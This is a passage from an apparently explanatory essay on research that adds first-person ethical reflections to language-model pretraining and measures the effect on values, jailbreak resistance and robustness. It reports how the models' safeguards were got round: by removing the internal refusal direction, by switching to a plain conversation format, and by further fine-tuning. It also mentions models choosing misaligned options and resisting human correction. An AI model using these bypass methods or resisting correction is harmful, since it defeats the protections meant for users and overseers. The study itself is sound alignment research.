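They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion. At each size, one version's training text had no reflections, another's had neither reflections nor flagged documents, and the others' had reflections throughout pretraining, in its final stage, or both. All versions then trained on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant answers in the voice of the reflections.

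At the larger size, the model with reflections throughout chose the action that fits the constitution 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the standard model and 25% by chance. In moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, it chose the misaligned option 18 percentage points less often. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest among 16 values in its choices, whereas learning and creativity ranked highest for the standard and filtered models. The standard model did best in one category, as it was the least likely to resist correction by humans.

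Reflections added only in the final stage hardly changed the model's values, whereas Tice and colleagues found that late stories work nearly as well as early ones. The stories described almost exactly the choices in the test, while the reflections commented on web pages unrelated to the dilemmas used to test the model. Late training may therefore be enough to teach specific behaviour but not a general outlook.

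The voice of the reflections mattered too. At the smaller model size, third-person reflections and neutral summaries left the constitution score close to the standard model's. If moral information alone were responsible for the effect, third-person reflections should have worked about as well, so the model apparently learned the values as those of a particular speaker.

Post-training then had to connect the assistant to that speaker. When Minder and colleagues replaced the answers in the 300,000 conversations with the original ones, which were not in the persona's voice, the advantage on the dilemmas largely disappeared. They also tried removing every conversation that cited one article of the constitution. The model with reflections still cited the missing article, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the standard model never did. Those citations can only have come from pretraining,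 though a model can cite an article without acting on it.

When even these models answered multiple-choice questions directly, they picked the first option about 95% of the time. To measure their values, the researchers had to rotate the options and add up the probabilities for each. The values are real patterns in those probabilities, but the answer to a single multiple-choice question mostly reflects which option was listed first.

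### The dispute over the early results

The researchers' preliminary results covered only the smaller models and focused on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into a harmful reply. On average, jailbreaks succeeded 1.7% of the time against the model trained with reflections throughout, 63% less often than against the standard model. Adding reflections only in the final stage seemed to work less well, and filtering had no clear benefit.

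Critics pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped between the models with early and late reflections, and between the filtered and standard models. The researchers accepted that some did, but thought the signal was still clear, partly because the model with early reflections had no weak spot on any of the five tests. The critics replied that this argument depended on one test of persuasive prompts, where the standard model's failure rate was already 0% and the filtered and late-reflection models' rates were 6%. In the full paper that test has 50 prompts, so 6% would mean three failures. The researchers agreed that the tests were close to saturated, meaning nearly all the models did too well for differences to show.

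The full paper largely supports the critics on this point. It uses eight sets of jailbreaks and usually counts an attack as successful if any of five attempts works. Average success rates against the smaller models ranged from 13.9% to 19.4%. Late reflections protected models at least as well as early ones at both sizes.

The case for early reflections therefore depends on the results about values, mostly those from the larger models. At the smaller size, the model with early reflections did better on the constitution test (37% against 26%) but chose the misaligned option in the dilemmas only about two points less often than the standard model. The gap was wider at the larger size, which Minder and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit grows with scale. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the confidence intervals do not include variation between training runs.

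Critics also suspected that filtering had failed because the filter was poor. The researchers replied that it caught most toxic text, though far from perfectly, and that other studies had also found no safety benefit from general toxicity filters. Their own later audit lends the objection more support. Of 975 documents that the classifier had put in its most harmful category, a much stronger model confirmed only 2.7% and judged 61% to be benign, including spam, safety data sheets and computer code. The filtered model had therefore lost mainly harmless pages, and the share of harmful text in the collection may be well below the 5.5% that the classifier reported. The audit did not check how much harmful text the classifier had missed, so the experiment provides little evidence about what an accurate filter would do.

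### What happens to the other personas

The evidence mostly suggests that these interventions add one decent persona to the model and leave the others as they were, rather than making every persona more decent.

Before post-training, the larger model with reflections scored 52.1% on the constitution test and the standard model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the reflections had improved every persona, the gap should already have been wide. But the researchers presented these questions as plain text, which may not have brought out the new persona. Putting the assistant's marker before the base model's answer would show whether the persona was already complete and only needed the marker to appear. The reflections may also have slightly affected other personas, because the model trained on them chose the misaligned option in plain-text dilemmas about four points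 less often throughout pretraining.

The finished models could still produce harmful replies. Minder and colleagues removed the internal direction that triggers refusals and, in a separate test, replaced the usual conversation format with a plain format. Either change made all the models easy to jailbreak, and the models with reflections lost the most protection. Further training on chemistry lessons raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in a small amount of the earlier safety training prevented this increase.

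The models' values were more durable than their refusals. After each of these changes, the models with early reflections still chose better than the others on the constitution test and the dilemmas. This suggests that the persona is more than a habit of refusing, but it does not show that the other personas changed.

Conditional training leaves the rest of the mixture in place by design, since the model also learns to predict the text that follows the "bad" marker. It is harder to tell whether adding stories about AI does the same, because Tice and colleagues tested only the character of an AI assistant. Researchers could check by asking the same models to continue a novel about a murderous computer or the diary of a human fraudster. If only the assistant had changed, both characters would behave as badly as before.

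None of these methods makes a model reconcile the conflicting views in its web text. The persona's values came from a constitution that a few researchers wrote and a single model applied, so any coherence in them comes mainly from the added text. Nobody has yet tested that coherence with the ladders or transitivity tests described earlier. The constitution also leaves some subjects open, possibly including animal testing. If models group authors by what they have in common, as Joshi and colleagues found with invented arithmetic, the persona's opinions on those subjects would probably come from the human authors it most resembles.
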